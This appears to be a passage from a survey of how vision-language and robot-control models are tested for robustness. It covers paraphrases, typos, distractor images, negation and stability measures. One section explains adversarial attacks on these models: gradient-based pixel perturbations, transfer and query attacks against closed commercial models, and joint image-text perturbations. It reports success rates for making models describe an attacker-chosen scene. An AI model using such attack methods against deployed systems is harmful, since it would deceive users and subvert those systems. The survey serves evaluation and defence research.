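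Even with the filter, the share of paraphrases that flipped the answer ranged from 3.3% to 36.8% across nine models. Swapping a word for a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", flipped 6–8% of answers. Reordering the sentence flipped 10–15%, and changing the framing, such as asking "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", flipped 25–35%. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat each rewording as the same question as the original. That is debatable for the change of framing, because weaker evidence may justify a "yes" to "any sign", and a radiologist might answer the two versions differently for a borderline X-ray.

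Answers change less often under simple rewordings that clearly preserve the question's meaning. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a test with eight phrasings of "What color is the {object}?" On average, the three main models gave the same answer as under the original wording 93.9% of the time, and 81.7% of items were stable across all eight. If the changes were independent, only $0.939^7 \approx 64\%$ of items would have been stable, so the changes are concentrated in certain items, as they are under small shifts.

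A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paraphrased multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumours. None of their four models showed a measurable change in accuracy, yet between 8% and 23% of answers changed. A robustness drop measures only the net change in accuracy, so answers that become wrong cancel out answers that become right, and a change from one wrong option to another doesn't count. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), most changes were from one wrong option to another. Rewording changed 21.8% of a Qwen model's answers on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade breast images, mostly to "none of the above".

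Wording can matter even more when the model acts. According to *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), one robot-control model succeeded in all 50 simulated attempts when told to "fire up the stove" but in only 6% when told to "turn on the stove". This was among the largest of many differences in the study, so it is an extreme case.

### Typos and distractions

As with blur, results for typing errors are hardest to interpret at the highest severity. In the examples from *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026), the mildest level produces "The elephnt is in ront of what?", which anyone can read, while level five produces "The elephan i nron oh?", from which no one could recover the question. Accuracy falls most at level five, but that drop is the least informative about the model because the question is unreadable.

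Readable typos seem to do modest harm. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) reports that character errors in medical questions lowered accuracy on closed-ended questions by 1.8% to 5.4%, while adding one unrelated sentence lowered it by 20%. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos hurt text-only models more on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as mathematics problems, than on simple classification.

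Irrelevant material is a harder test, because the model has to work out what to ignore. *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) adds unrelated pictures or misleading hints to school science questions. One example puts "The Earth is actually flat" before a question about whether an object is shiny. The 8,100 samples cover four cases: a distracting picture or hint is added either where the question had none or alongside a useful one.

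Most models lost several points when a hint was added. VL-Rethinker and MM-EUREKA, two models trained to reason before answering, lost 5.8 and 6.7 points, about as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost 7.0. Reasoning therefore did not clearly protect the small models, though OpenAI's o4-mini lost only 0.4 points.

Other results in the paper need more caution. Accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VL-Rethinker and MM-EUREKA when a distracting picture accompanied a useful one. An irrelevant picture shouldn't help, and such similar gains in three models suggest that something else differed between the two conditions. In the analysis of VL-Rethinker's hints, 2.9% of answers went from right to wrong, which can't produce the 5.8-point drop in the main results.

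Liu and colleagues also conclude that distracting text generally does more harm than distracting pictures, but on their second benchmark, built from everyday photographs, pictures did more harm for two of the three models they report. Qwen2-VL's score fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with extra text and to 57.0% with an unrelated picture. Some of the models, including InternVL2, had trained on the original science questions, which may have made them look more robust on the first benchmark.

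*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, November 2026) is a cleaner experiment on extra pictures. It took 9,052 questions that need one picture and added up to five others, excluding any that were enough to answer the question by themselves. The scores of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters fell by an average of 3.7 points with one extra picture and 13.3 with five. Plain black pictures of the same size lowered scores by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, so most of the drop came from the content of the pictures rather than the length of the input.

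Irrelevant pictures interfered with the models' answers even after the models had identified the right one. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which of the six pictures to use recovered only 18% of the lost accuracy, while removing the other pictures after a correct choice recovered all of it. Huynh and colleagues then blocked the connections in the network's middle layers that carry information from the irrelevant pictures to the question's tokens. This fixed 47% of the failures and made 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

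Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, inserted extra objects into photographs and had people check that the original object was unchanged. The four reasoning models became less accurate but did not reason for longer. When a mathematics question contained irrelevant sentences, the models reasoned for longer and still did worse. In the photographs, the loss of accuracy also depended on the kind of object added. A bird cage did little harm in a picture of a bird but much more in a picture of a vehicle.

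### Stable answers are right more often

None of these tests require knowing the correct answer, so a link between stability and correctness would be very useful. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a clear link for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, where the model's accuracy on the original inputs is 78.7%. The last column below follows from the other two columns and that accuracy.

| Seed is stable under | Share of seeds | Accuracy if stable | Accuracy if not |
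|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 67% | 85% | 66% |
| Translations | 61% | 87% | 66% |
| Picture changes | 71% | 88% | 56% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 69% |

The split for picture changes is striking. The model gets 88% of visually stable seeds right and only a little over half of the rest. (The 71% doesn't match the 64% that the earlier results imply. With 64%, the last figure in that row would be 62%, which is still a large gap.)

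Stability probably works because it tracks the model's confidence. The correlation between visual stability and confidence is 0.76. Visual and language entropy also share information, about 72% of which disappears once confidence is held fixed. Running the model on 27 altered pictures is therefore partly a compute-heavy way to measure its confidence, but it is valuable when a company doesn't reveal that confidence or when the reported confidence is unreliable.

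Small models can help predict when a large one is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the stability of the open models' answers to predict which questions Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. Gemini's overall accuracy was 82%, but the classifier could pick out a set of answers that were 92% correct and that contained 40% of all Gemini's correct answers. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence, at the same 92% accuracy, captured only 21% of its correct answers. This is strong evidence that some questions are hard for many models at once, even though stability was only weakly correlated between any two open models (0.11 to 0.35). The classifier was trained on marked Gemini answers from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a new kind of question.

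In a follow-up, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested the link between agreement and correctness where the right answer is beyond dispute. They drew the same data as a chart in eight styles, so any disagreement had to come from the model. Between a chart the model's majority answer got right and one it got wrong, the right one showed more agreement 86% to 91% of the time (counting ties as half), depending on the model. Taking the majority answer across styles also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 64.4% to 70.1%, while sampling eight answers to a single drawing didn't help. Most of the disagreement they could trace to style came from the choice of plotting software.

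Khanbayov and Kurban also worked out when agreement guarantees a right answer. Let $p$ be the share of drawings that get the right answer and $\beta$ the share that get the most common wrong one. Suppose the errors are spread out enough that the most common wrong answer makes up at most $1/L$ of them. Then

$$\beta \le \frac{1-p}{L} \le \frac{1}{L}$$

and any answer that more than $1/L$ of the drawings share must be right. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so $L = 1$ and no amount of agreement is a guarantee. For charts where the majority was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50. That puts the threshold at two thirds to three quarters for a typical case, but about half of those charts had more concentrated errors and would need a higher one.

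Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, found that for 10.8% of chart questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a wrong answer even though at least three quarters of its answers agreed across different drawings of the same chart. A model that misreads a logarithmic axis will misread it in every colour scheme. Stability can also come from ignoring the picture. SlideChat, the most stable of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, answered 74.8% of slide questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it.

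Stability is also weaker evidence of capability once developers train for it. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers in five runs. On chart types left out of the training, the model's answers agreed more often after every run, but the accuracy of its majority answers fell by 10 to 27 points. Huynh and colleagues trained the same model to give the same answer with five distracting pictures as with none, and its accuracy rose by 16 points. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the right option placed in each position in turn. The different training targets probably explain the different results. Huynh and colleagues used the model's answer to an easier input, which was more often right, whereas a majority vote over equally hard charts taught the model to repeat its mistakes.

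## Can a model be stable and still wrong?

Suppose a model answers 100 counting questions, each about a different photograph, and gets 80 right. A tester makes ten mild variants of each photograph. The model gives every variant the same answer as the original, so it gets the same 20 questions wrong every time. Its robustness drop is 80 − 80 = 0 points, and because no answer ever changes, its stability is complete. The model answers incorrectly on 200 of the 1,000 variants, but neither measure counts these errors.

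Each altered input counts as one of $N$ trials. The robustness drop depends only on the trials that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The $n_{WW}$ trials that are wrong both before and after the alteration, called *consistent errors*, don't affect the drop, and a repeated mistake counts as stable. Perhaps all 20 photographs in the example show overlapping coins, and the model counts each overlapping pair as one coin. A blur or a small shift leaves the overlap in place, so the comparison doesn't reveal the cause.

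### Consistent errors in real tests

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts for Qwen3-VL-2B on multiple-choice questions from SEEDBench. The researchers shifted, cropped, shrank and rotated the images, and added short text to them, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues did.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 48,836 | 2,821 |
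| Wrong before | 2,690 | 29,436 |

The robustness drop is $(2{,}821 - 2{,}690)/83{,}783$, or 0.16 percentage points. The model was wrong both before and after the change in 35% of trials. Judging by the published rates of changed answers, it switched from one wrong option to another in roughly 1,700 of those trials and gave the same wrong answer both times in the rest, which are about a third of all trials.

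The texts make the drop look slightly too small. Each text named an option the model had not chosen, so that option could be correct only if the model's original answer was wrong. Without the texts, the drop is 0.45 points, still tiny compared with the consistent errors.

Wani and colleagues tested eight models on SEEDBench, and the most stable was also the least accurate. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B changed its answer at least once for 19.9% of pictures and got 33.0% of the original questions right. Qwen3-VL-4B changed its answer at least once for 47.6% of pictures but got 65.4% of the original questions right.

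Repeating a test has the same limitation. *Frame Evidence* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about several pictures at once, ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B twice on the same 288 questions. The two runs agreed on 281 questions (97.6%), and both were wrong on 203.

### Ignoring the instruction

A model can also appear robust because it hardly uses the input that the tester changes. The clearest case comes from robotics, where vision-language-action models are built much like VLMs but output movements for a robot arm instead of text. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and varied seven aspects of it. Moving the camera lowered success rates by about 62 points on average. Rewriting the instruction lowered them by 25, less than any other change except new background textures.

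Some of the rewrites were hard, such as one that changed "push the plate to the front of the stove" to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" and described the destination just as wordily. Even so, OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model might understand varied language well, it might pick out a few keywords, or it might do the task mostly from what the camera shows.

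In the first of two checks, OpenVLA-OFT received no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's Object tasks, which involve picking up a particular item, and fell substantially only on the long, multi-step tasks. The second check kept the scene and changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robots usually carried out the original task. In one recorded case, the instruction named the butter and the robot took the soup.

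Changing the goal is a much more informative test than rewording the instruction. A model that ignores the words passes the rewording test because the correct movement stays the same, but it fails when the tester changes the goal.

Fei and colleagues exaggerate when they say that models tend to ignore instructions "completely". A model that did so would lose nothing when the wording changed, but every model lost at least 14 points. The oldest one, OpenVLA, fell from 76.5% to 26.8%. A model might also understand the new goal but fail to carry it out because it never practised that movement in that scene. The recorded attempts are evidence against this, since the robots went for the old object. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a follow-up benchmark that measures understanding and execution separately. It has 50 tasks with new instructions in LIBERO's scenes, and it scores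 both whether the gripper touches the named object and whether the robot finishes the task.

LIBERO is part of the problem, because a model can complete many of its tasks without being told what to do. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with one generic command such as "do something". A version of the robot model π0 still completed 96.2% of the Object tasks, 79.0% of the Spatial tasks and 69.4% of the Long tasks, but only 5.4% of the Goal tasks. *LangForce* (2026) gives a likely reason. LIBERO's training and test scenes are very similar, and the scenes in the Goal suite don't make clear which task the robot should do. In the other suites, a model can mostly recognise the scene and repeat what it learned there, so training does little to make it use the instructions.

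VLMs can ignore the image in the same way, so Saxena and colleagues measured visual gain, the accuracy a model loses without the image.

### Tests in which the answer should change

Adding "not" to a question is a small edit that reverses the answer. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions from 20 existing datasets, changing "Who wrote this book?" to "Who did not write this book?", for example. Each question kept two options, the original right answer and one wrong answer, and the wrong answer became the correct one. In a check of 100 questions, GPT-4o had negated 97 correctly.

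The 20 models tested scored an average of 29.7 points lower on the negated questions. At least nine scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing at random. Only a systematic error can produce scores that low, and the obvious explanation is that the models answered as if "not" were absent.

A rough model shows how often this happened. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy on the original two-option questions, and let $h$ be the share of negated questions in which it takes "not" into account. If the negation changes nothing else, then

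$$\text{accuracy on negated questions} = hp + (1-h)(1-p)$$

Molmo-1B scored 80.7% on the original questions and 32.2% on the negated ones, which gives $h \approx 0.21$. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 92.2% and 72.7%, so $h \approx 0.77$. Zhang and colleagues call Qwen2-VL-72B the best model, but Molmo-72B scored higher on the negated questions in their results, at 74.5%. The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89% right. Most of their errors came from missing specialist knowledge rather than from the negation.

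The same formula accounts for one of their odder findings, a hint that accuracy on negated questions first falls and then rises as models grow. If $h$ is below one half, a higher $p$ lowers the score, because a model that overlooks "not" gets the negated question wrong exactly when it knows the answer to the original. Zhang and colleagues give essentially this explanation, but it doesn't fit one of the model families they cite. Between the 8- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Cambrian, accuracy on the original questions barely changed (83.8% and 83.6%), while accuracy on the negated ones fell from 55.7% to 50.3%, so the larger version must have been worse at handling negation itself.

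A model may respond to a negating word and still answer wrongly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested text-only models and found that Llama-3.1 had a measured sensitivity to negation of 98.8%, but answered only 54.6% of negated prompts correctly, against 95.5% of affirmative ones. The word affected the model's preferences without reliably producing the right answer. A tester therefore has to check that the new answer is correct, not just that it is different.

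In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP and related models. These models turn a picture and a sentence into two vectors and measure how well the vectors match, instead of writing answers. Many VLMs use such a model as their image encoder, but results for CLIP don't automatically apply to VLMs, because a VLM processes the question with a full language model.

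The NegBench benchmark has 79,000 examples and two main tasks. In the first, the model searches for pictures that match a description such as "a beach with no people". On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, three versions of CLIP ranked the right picture in the top five about seven percentage points less often when a negated statement was added to the description. In the second task, the model chooses among four descriptions of a picture. Each description may say that something is present, that something is absent, or both.

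On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the correct description 82% of the time when that description named what was present, and 3% of the time when it named what was absent. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Suppose a picture shows a dog and no cat. The correct option is "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one is "This image does not include a dog". A model that matches nouns and ignores "not" would choose the wrong sentence because it mentions the dog. When models made mistakes, they often chose sentences like this one.

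Training on negated captions has helped CLIP-type models somewhat. *HANCLIP* (2026) improved NegBench scores for every model tested, but the gains were larger for descriptions that combine presence and absence than for purely negative ones.

Recent VLMs still have trouble with negation. *NegT2IBench* (2026) used models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge whether generated pictures matched their descriptions. For statements that something was absent, the best judge's agreement with people was 60.7 (0 is chance and 100 is perfect) when the question was phrased positively. When the question was phrased negatively, every judge scored between 2.3 and 43.5. In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked current models to describe what was dangerously missing from a scene, such as the guard on an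 angle grinder, and the models struggled.

The other approach is to keep the question and change the picture, as *NaturalBench* (2024) does with its paired photographs. A model that always says "yes" never gets both halves of a pair right. The dataset contains 10,000 human-verified samples. Across 55 models, a common failing was to give the same answer whatever the picture showed. Even GPT-4o was far behind people, who scored above 90%. *NaturalBench* targets questions that models get wrong, so these scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary photographs.

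*CDH-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to pictures that contradict common sense. For instance, an edited picture might show a dog with five legs. On yes/no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% on ordinary pictures and 63.7% on contradictory ones, probably because it often answered from what such scenes usually contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on the contradictory pictures (90.3%) than on the ordinary ones (87.7%), so not all current models share this weakness. But Gemini showed a milder form of it on multiple-choice questions, scoring 89.0% on ordinary pictures and 81.7% on contradictory ones.

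### What changes inside the model when the answer doesn't

Wani and colleagues also looked for instability that doesn't show up in the answers. They recorded vectors from the last layer of the language model, both just before the answer and averaged over the answer's tokens. They call the distance between the vectors for the original and altered pictures *drift*. To judge its size, they divided it by the average distance between the vectors for randomly chosen, unrelated pictures.

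For Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting, cropping, shrinking and rotating the picture moved the vectors by 4% to 9% of that distance. Writing text on the picture moved them by 78%. Wani and colleagues conclude that a model can keep its answer while its internal state moves to a region that unrelated pictures normally occupy.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The 78% comes from answers the model wrote in its own words, so a change of phrasing also counts as drift. The average also doesn't separate out the trials in which the answer changed. Wani and colleagues prefer the measurements taken before the answer. In those, the text still had the largest effect, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.87, compared with 0.99 for a shift (1 means the same direction). But in Gemma-3-4B, even with freely written answers, text moved the vectors by only about 18% of the distance between unrelated pictures.

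Some drift is also desirable. When "Answer is B" is written across a photograph, a model that reads well should represent the added words. To show that drift is dangerous, a tester would have to take pictures on which the model's answers stayed the same, split them by drift, and find that the model fails more often on the high-drift pictures under the next alteration. Wani and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic and don't run this experiment.

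They also measured how smoothly the visual tokens vary across the picture, using *Dirichlet energy*:

$$E(Z) = \sum_{(i,j)\sim(i',j')} \lVert z_{i,j} - z_{i',j'} \rVert^2$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is the vector for the patch in row $i$ and column $j$, and the sum runs over neighbouring patches. The energy is large when adjacent patches have very different vectors. For shifted pictures, it rose by 10.3 on average over all trials and by 15.3 when the answer changed. The standard deviation was about 68 in both cases, so the energy is little help in predicting whether a particular answer will change.

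On SEEDBench, answers change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. The pattern is different on POPE, a hallucination test that asks whether a given object is in the picture. A model hallucinates when it says yes to an object that isn't there. When Wani and colleagues showed them a blank picture, the models answered "no" to almost every question.

This default answer explains the difference. An alteration often weakens the visual evidence for an object, which moves the model towards "no". That corrects the model if it had wrongly reported a bicycle, but may make it miss a real one. Multiple-choice questions on SEEDBench have no shared default, so weaker evidence changes the answers in various directions. A tester who counted only hallucinations could therefore conclude that rotating a picture makes a model more accurate, when it has actually made the model less able to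 detect objects. Text and cropping were exceptions, as they more often produced new hallucinations.

### Hardened encoders and natural pictures

Developers can train an image encoder for stability through adversarial fine-tuning, in which they search for tiny pixel changes that alter its output and train it to resist them. "Robust CLIP" is a family of encoders trained this way. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, along with standard CLIP and other models, on inputs that mislead models without a pixel-level attack.

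One set was ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs. Its makers kept only pictures that an older classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, though people recognise about 90% of them. Another set, RTA-100, contains 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word physically attached, such as a mug labelled "dog". Robust CLIP scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, lower than standard CLIP on both. Across the whole study, which also covered outlining objects and answering questions, the hardened encoders did worse than the standard ones in most cases.

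Jia and colleagues infer that resistance to artificial pixel changes doesn't transfer to natural difficulties. This is plausible, because a sticker with a word on it is very different from a tiny pixel change. Their maps of which regions the encoder relied on also showed that Robust CLIP still gave weight to misleading text. Testing the stronger claim, that hardening *amplifies* the weakness, would require comparing each hardened encoder with the exact model it came from, but the study compares a group of six hardened encoders with a group of four standard ones. Hardening can also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a general loss of accuracy may explain part of the gap.

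### Reporting accuracy and stability together

Defenders of stability tests can reply that nobody designed them to measure accuracy, so not measuring it isn't a flaw. Hendrycks and Dietterich deliberately left the correct label out of their formula for perturbation robustness. In the counting example, also reporting the clean accuracy of 80% shows that 20 answers are wrong.

This reply is right as far as it goes. For yes/no questions, three published numbers are even enough to recover the share of consistent errors. With clean accuracy $a$, robustness drop $d$ and share of changed answers $s$, all as fractions of the trials,

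$$\frac{n_{WW}}{N} = 1 - a - \frac{s - d}{2}$$

In the counting example, if the questions are yes/no, $a = 0.8$ and $d = s = 0$, so 20% of the trials are consistent errors. A second model with the same accuracy and drop could change its answer in 40% of trials. It would have no consistent errors, because every wrong answer would become right under the perturbation and an equal number of right answers would become wrong. Accuracy and drop alone can't distinguish the two models. With more than two options, an answer can change from one wrong option to another, so the formula no longer holds and testers should publish the four counts directly.

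Reporting both numbers is enough if a user wants to know the average error rate, if the test questions resemble the ones the model will face, and if each question requires all of its inputs. LIBERO does not meet the last condition, because a model can do most of LIBERO's tasks without the instruction.

The second condition is harder to check. If none of the 100 photographs in the counting test shows more than ten objects, a model could answer every question correctly, under every blur and shift, and still be unable to count a crowd, because these mild alterations don't add objects to a photograph.

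## What does searching over perturbations add?

A fixed suite can only find the failures that its list of alterations causes. A search keeps changing the input until the model fails or the budget runs out. Searches that adjust individual pixels have lowered the accuracy of even the large commercial models. Results are more mixed for searches that combine ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and misspelling. In the main study of this kind, a small Qwen model located objects correctly in thousands of corrupted versions of most pictures, but failed about half the time once the search could also edit the prompt.

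### Pixels chosen to cause a mistake

Let $x$ be a picture with the correct answer $y$. Let $L(f(x'), y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the answer of model $f$ to an altered picture $x'$ gets worse. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define the worst-case loss within a perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

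$D$ measures the distance between the two pictures, usually as the largest change to any single colour value. With $\varepsilon = 16/255$, each colour value can move by at most 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this formula equals $1 - A_{\text{all}}$, with $A_{\text{all}}$ computed over every picture inside the bound instead of a list of $K$ perturbations. No one can try all of those pictures, so an attack gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss.

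An attacker with full access to the model ("white-box" access) can calculate its gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction and repeats:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x'_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the picture back inside the bound if a step has left it.

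Companies don't publish the weights of their best models, so attackers usually have only black-box access. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends the target model slightly different pictures and uses its responses to decide what to change next, which is a form of adaptive search. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs the gradient method on a freely available model, called a surrogate, and then sends the resulting picture to the target. A transfer attack is also a search, but it isn't adaptive because it doesn't use the target's responses.

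Li, Yang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), used a transfer attack to make VLMs answer questions wrongly. Their surrogate was a version of CLIP. The attack pushes CLIP's vector for the picture away from its vector for a correct caption, and it weakens the most distinctive features in CLIP's middle layers. A small trained network also stands in for the target's connector. They altered 1,000 photographs in 30 steps each, within the bound of 16/255, and used the 5,162 questions that go with them. Accuracy fell for every model, as these five examples show (in per cent):

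| Model | Original pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0 | 52.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| Claude-4.5 | 72.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7 | 57.9 |

Average accuracy fell from 58.3% to 35.1% on questions with numeric answers and from 82.7% to 68.7% on yes/no questions. Yes/no accuracy had less room to fall because random guessing gets about half of those questions right. Using a larger language model with the same encoder hardly helped, as expected if the attack corrupts the visual tokens, since the larger model still receives the same corrupted tokens.

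The attack may look more effective than it is, because Li and colleagues trained the stand-in connector on the same split of the COCO dataset that they took their test photographs from.

Newer commercial models are also vulnerable. Nie and colleagues made ten of them describe a scene of the attacker's choosing instead of the one shown, with an average success rate of 77.1%. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Claude-4.6. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably protect them.

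Attackers can alter the text as well. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) introduces Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy, which searches for one image perturbation and one text perturbation that work together on any picture and question. The goal was to make the model say "I am sorry", and the score measured how close its output came to that phrase in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. On one set of pictures, LLaVA's output scored 0.69 with the image perturbation alone, 0.68 with the text perturbation alone, 0.79 with both but no joint optimisation, and 0.87 with both optimised together.

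These scores are weak evidence of wrong answers. An output can be fairly close in meaning to "I am sorry" without being a mistake, and outputs for unaltered inputs already scored about 0.42. The text perturbation also shifts the vectors that represent the words, a change an ordinary user can't make by typing a prompt. Fang and colleagues give the bound on the image perturbation as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another, so it isn't clear how visible the changes were.

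### Would anyone meet such a picture?

Cameras don't produce noise computed to mislead CLIP. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) makes the stronger objection that even attackers rarely need such noise. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright filter, but can make large, obvious changes, such as cropping the picture or filming it off a television screen, because viewers don't mind. Other attackers don't have to start from a particular photograph and can use any picture they like. The paper concludes that most research on defences against tiny perturbations studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security problem.

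The security reply is that an adversary chooses the inputs, so how rarely a bad input occurs by chance doesn't matter. Carlini and colleagues add an argument about accidents. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has only a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.001$$

If a determined attacker can't make the system fail, that is much better evidence that it won't fail by accident. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats very well, and that a model can resist tiny changes and still fail under realistic ones. But they think a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic attacks.

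The reply is convincing for a content filter that people are trying to fool. It is much less relevant to someone who only wants to know how often a model will misread their receipts, because a one-in-a-billion failure is no problem for them.

The two aims can even conflict. Li and colleagues also attacked a LLaVA model with the hardened Robust-CLIP encoder. Its accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 65.2%, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 81.5% to 60.2%. The hardened model is therefore better on attacked pictures and 13 points worse on ordinary ones. If all mistakes cost the same, it is the better choice only when more than about 73% of the pictures are attacks. (The two models may differ in more than the hardening, so the exact figure means little.)

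A search can also be limited to changes that someone could make in the real world. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), for example, describes a genetic search over the position, colour and angle of triangular patches of light. Larger changes like these might also change the right answer. According to *VLTest* (2026), even attacks that optimise small pixel changes against a surrogate model assume, without checking, that the right answer stays the same.

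### How MoST searches

Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, search over the kinds of damage that a fixed suite would contain. Their tool, MoST, tests whether a model fails more easily when the image, the text, or both are damaged. They call this *modality sensitivity*, where a modality is a type of input such as image or text. MoST needs only the model's answers, not its weights.

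The task is to draw a box around each object of the kinds named in the prompt, giving the coordinates in JSON. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

In MoST, each test is a list of 20 severities between 0 and 1. Twelve control changes to the image, including blur, noise, fog, snow, elastic distortion and blocked-out patches. The other eight control changes to the prompt, such as misspellings, synonyms, words that sound alike ("ella font" for "elephant") and irrelevant text before or after the instruction. Saxena and colleagues used three fixed levels, but MoST can use any value in between and apply several changes at once.

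All these changes share a budget of 1. The search can use one corruption at full strength or several weak ones, and in the joint setting, the more of the budget it uses on the image, the less it has for the text. Without a budget, the search could set every change to its maximum strength.

Each candidate gets three scores, and lower is better for all of them:

- **Localisation.** MoST pairs the predicted boxes $\mathcal{B}$ with the correct boxes $\mathcal{G}$ in the way that gives the highest total IoU, then divides that total by $\max(|\mathcal{B}|,|\mathcal{G}|)$. Missing and surplus boxes therefore lower the score, and an empty answer scores 0.
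- **Change to the image.** This is $\lVert i - i' \rVert_F / \sqrt{HWC}$, the root-mean-square difference between the original picture $i$ and the altered one $i'$, where $HWC$ is the number of colour values.
- **Change to the prompt.** An embedding model turns both prompts into vectors, and the score is the cosine distance between them.

The scores conflict, because heavier damage usually causes more mistakes. MoST therefore uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals. It starts with 50 random candidates and favours those for which no other candidate is at least as good on all three scores and better on one. It then mixes and mutates the survivors' severities to produce the next generation, and scales back any candidate that exceeds the budget. It runs for at most 100 further generations, so it tries up to $50 \times 101 = 5{,}050$ candidates per seed.

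A run stops early once one candidate has an IoU of at most 0.25, an image change of at most 0.1 and a prompt change of at most 0.3. The image limit is looser than the one Li and colleagues used. A root-mean-square change of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 255-step scale, whereas they allowed no colour value to move by more than 16.

Weissl and colleagues planned 4,800 runs, covering four models, four scene types and three settings (image only, text only and joint), with 100 seeds for each combination. For each model, they excluded seeds that it already got wrong, meaning that its IoU on the unaltered image was below 0.5.

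### What MoST found

The clearest results are for Qwen3-VL-4B on pictures of a single object, where 95 of the 100 seeds were usable. The table shows the percentage of seeds that counted as failures, from the strictest criterion to the loosest.

| What counts as a failure | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the wrong place | 4.2 | 43.2 | 52.6 |
| Wrong place, or no boxes | 5.3 | 93.7 | 89.5 |
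| Wrong place, no boxes, or malformed output | 6.3 | 93.7 | 92.6 |

The gap between 4.2% and 52.6% is far too large to be luck. Weissl and colleagues compare settings with McNemar's test, which uses only the seeds that fail in one setting but not the other. If the settings were equally effective, each of these seeds would be equally likely to fail in either one. The counts are 4 and 50, and the probability of so uneven a split would then be below one in a billion.

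Most of that gap comes from editing the text, though. Editing the prompt alone made Qwen3-VL misplace its boxes in 43.2% of cases, which is not statistically significantly different from the joint search. Across all models and scenes, joint and text-only search differed significantly in only one case, where text-only search did better.

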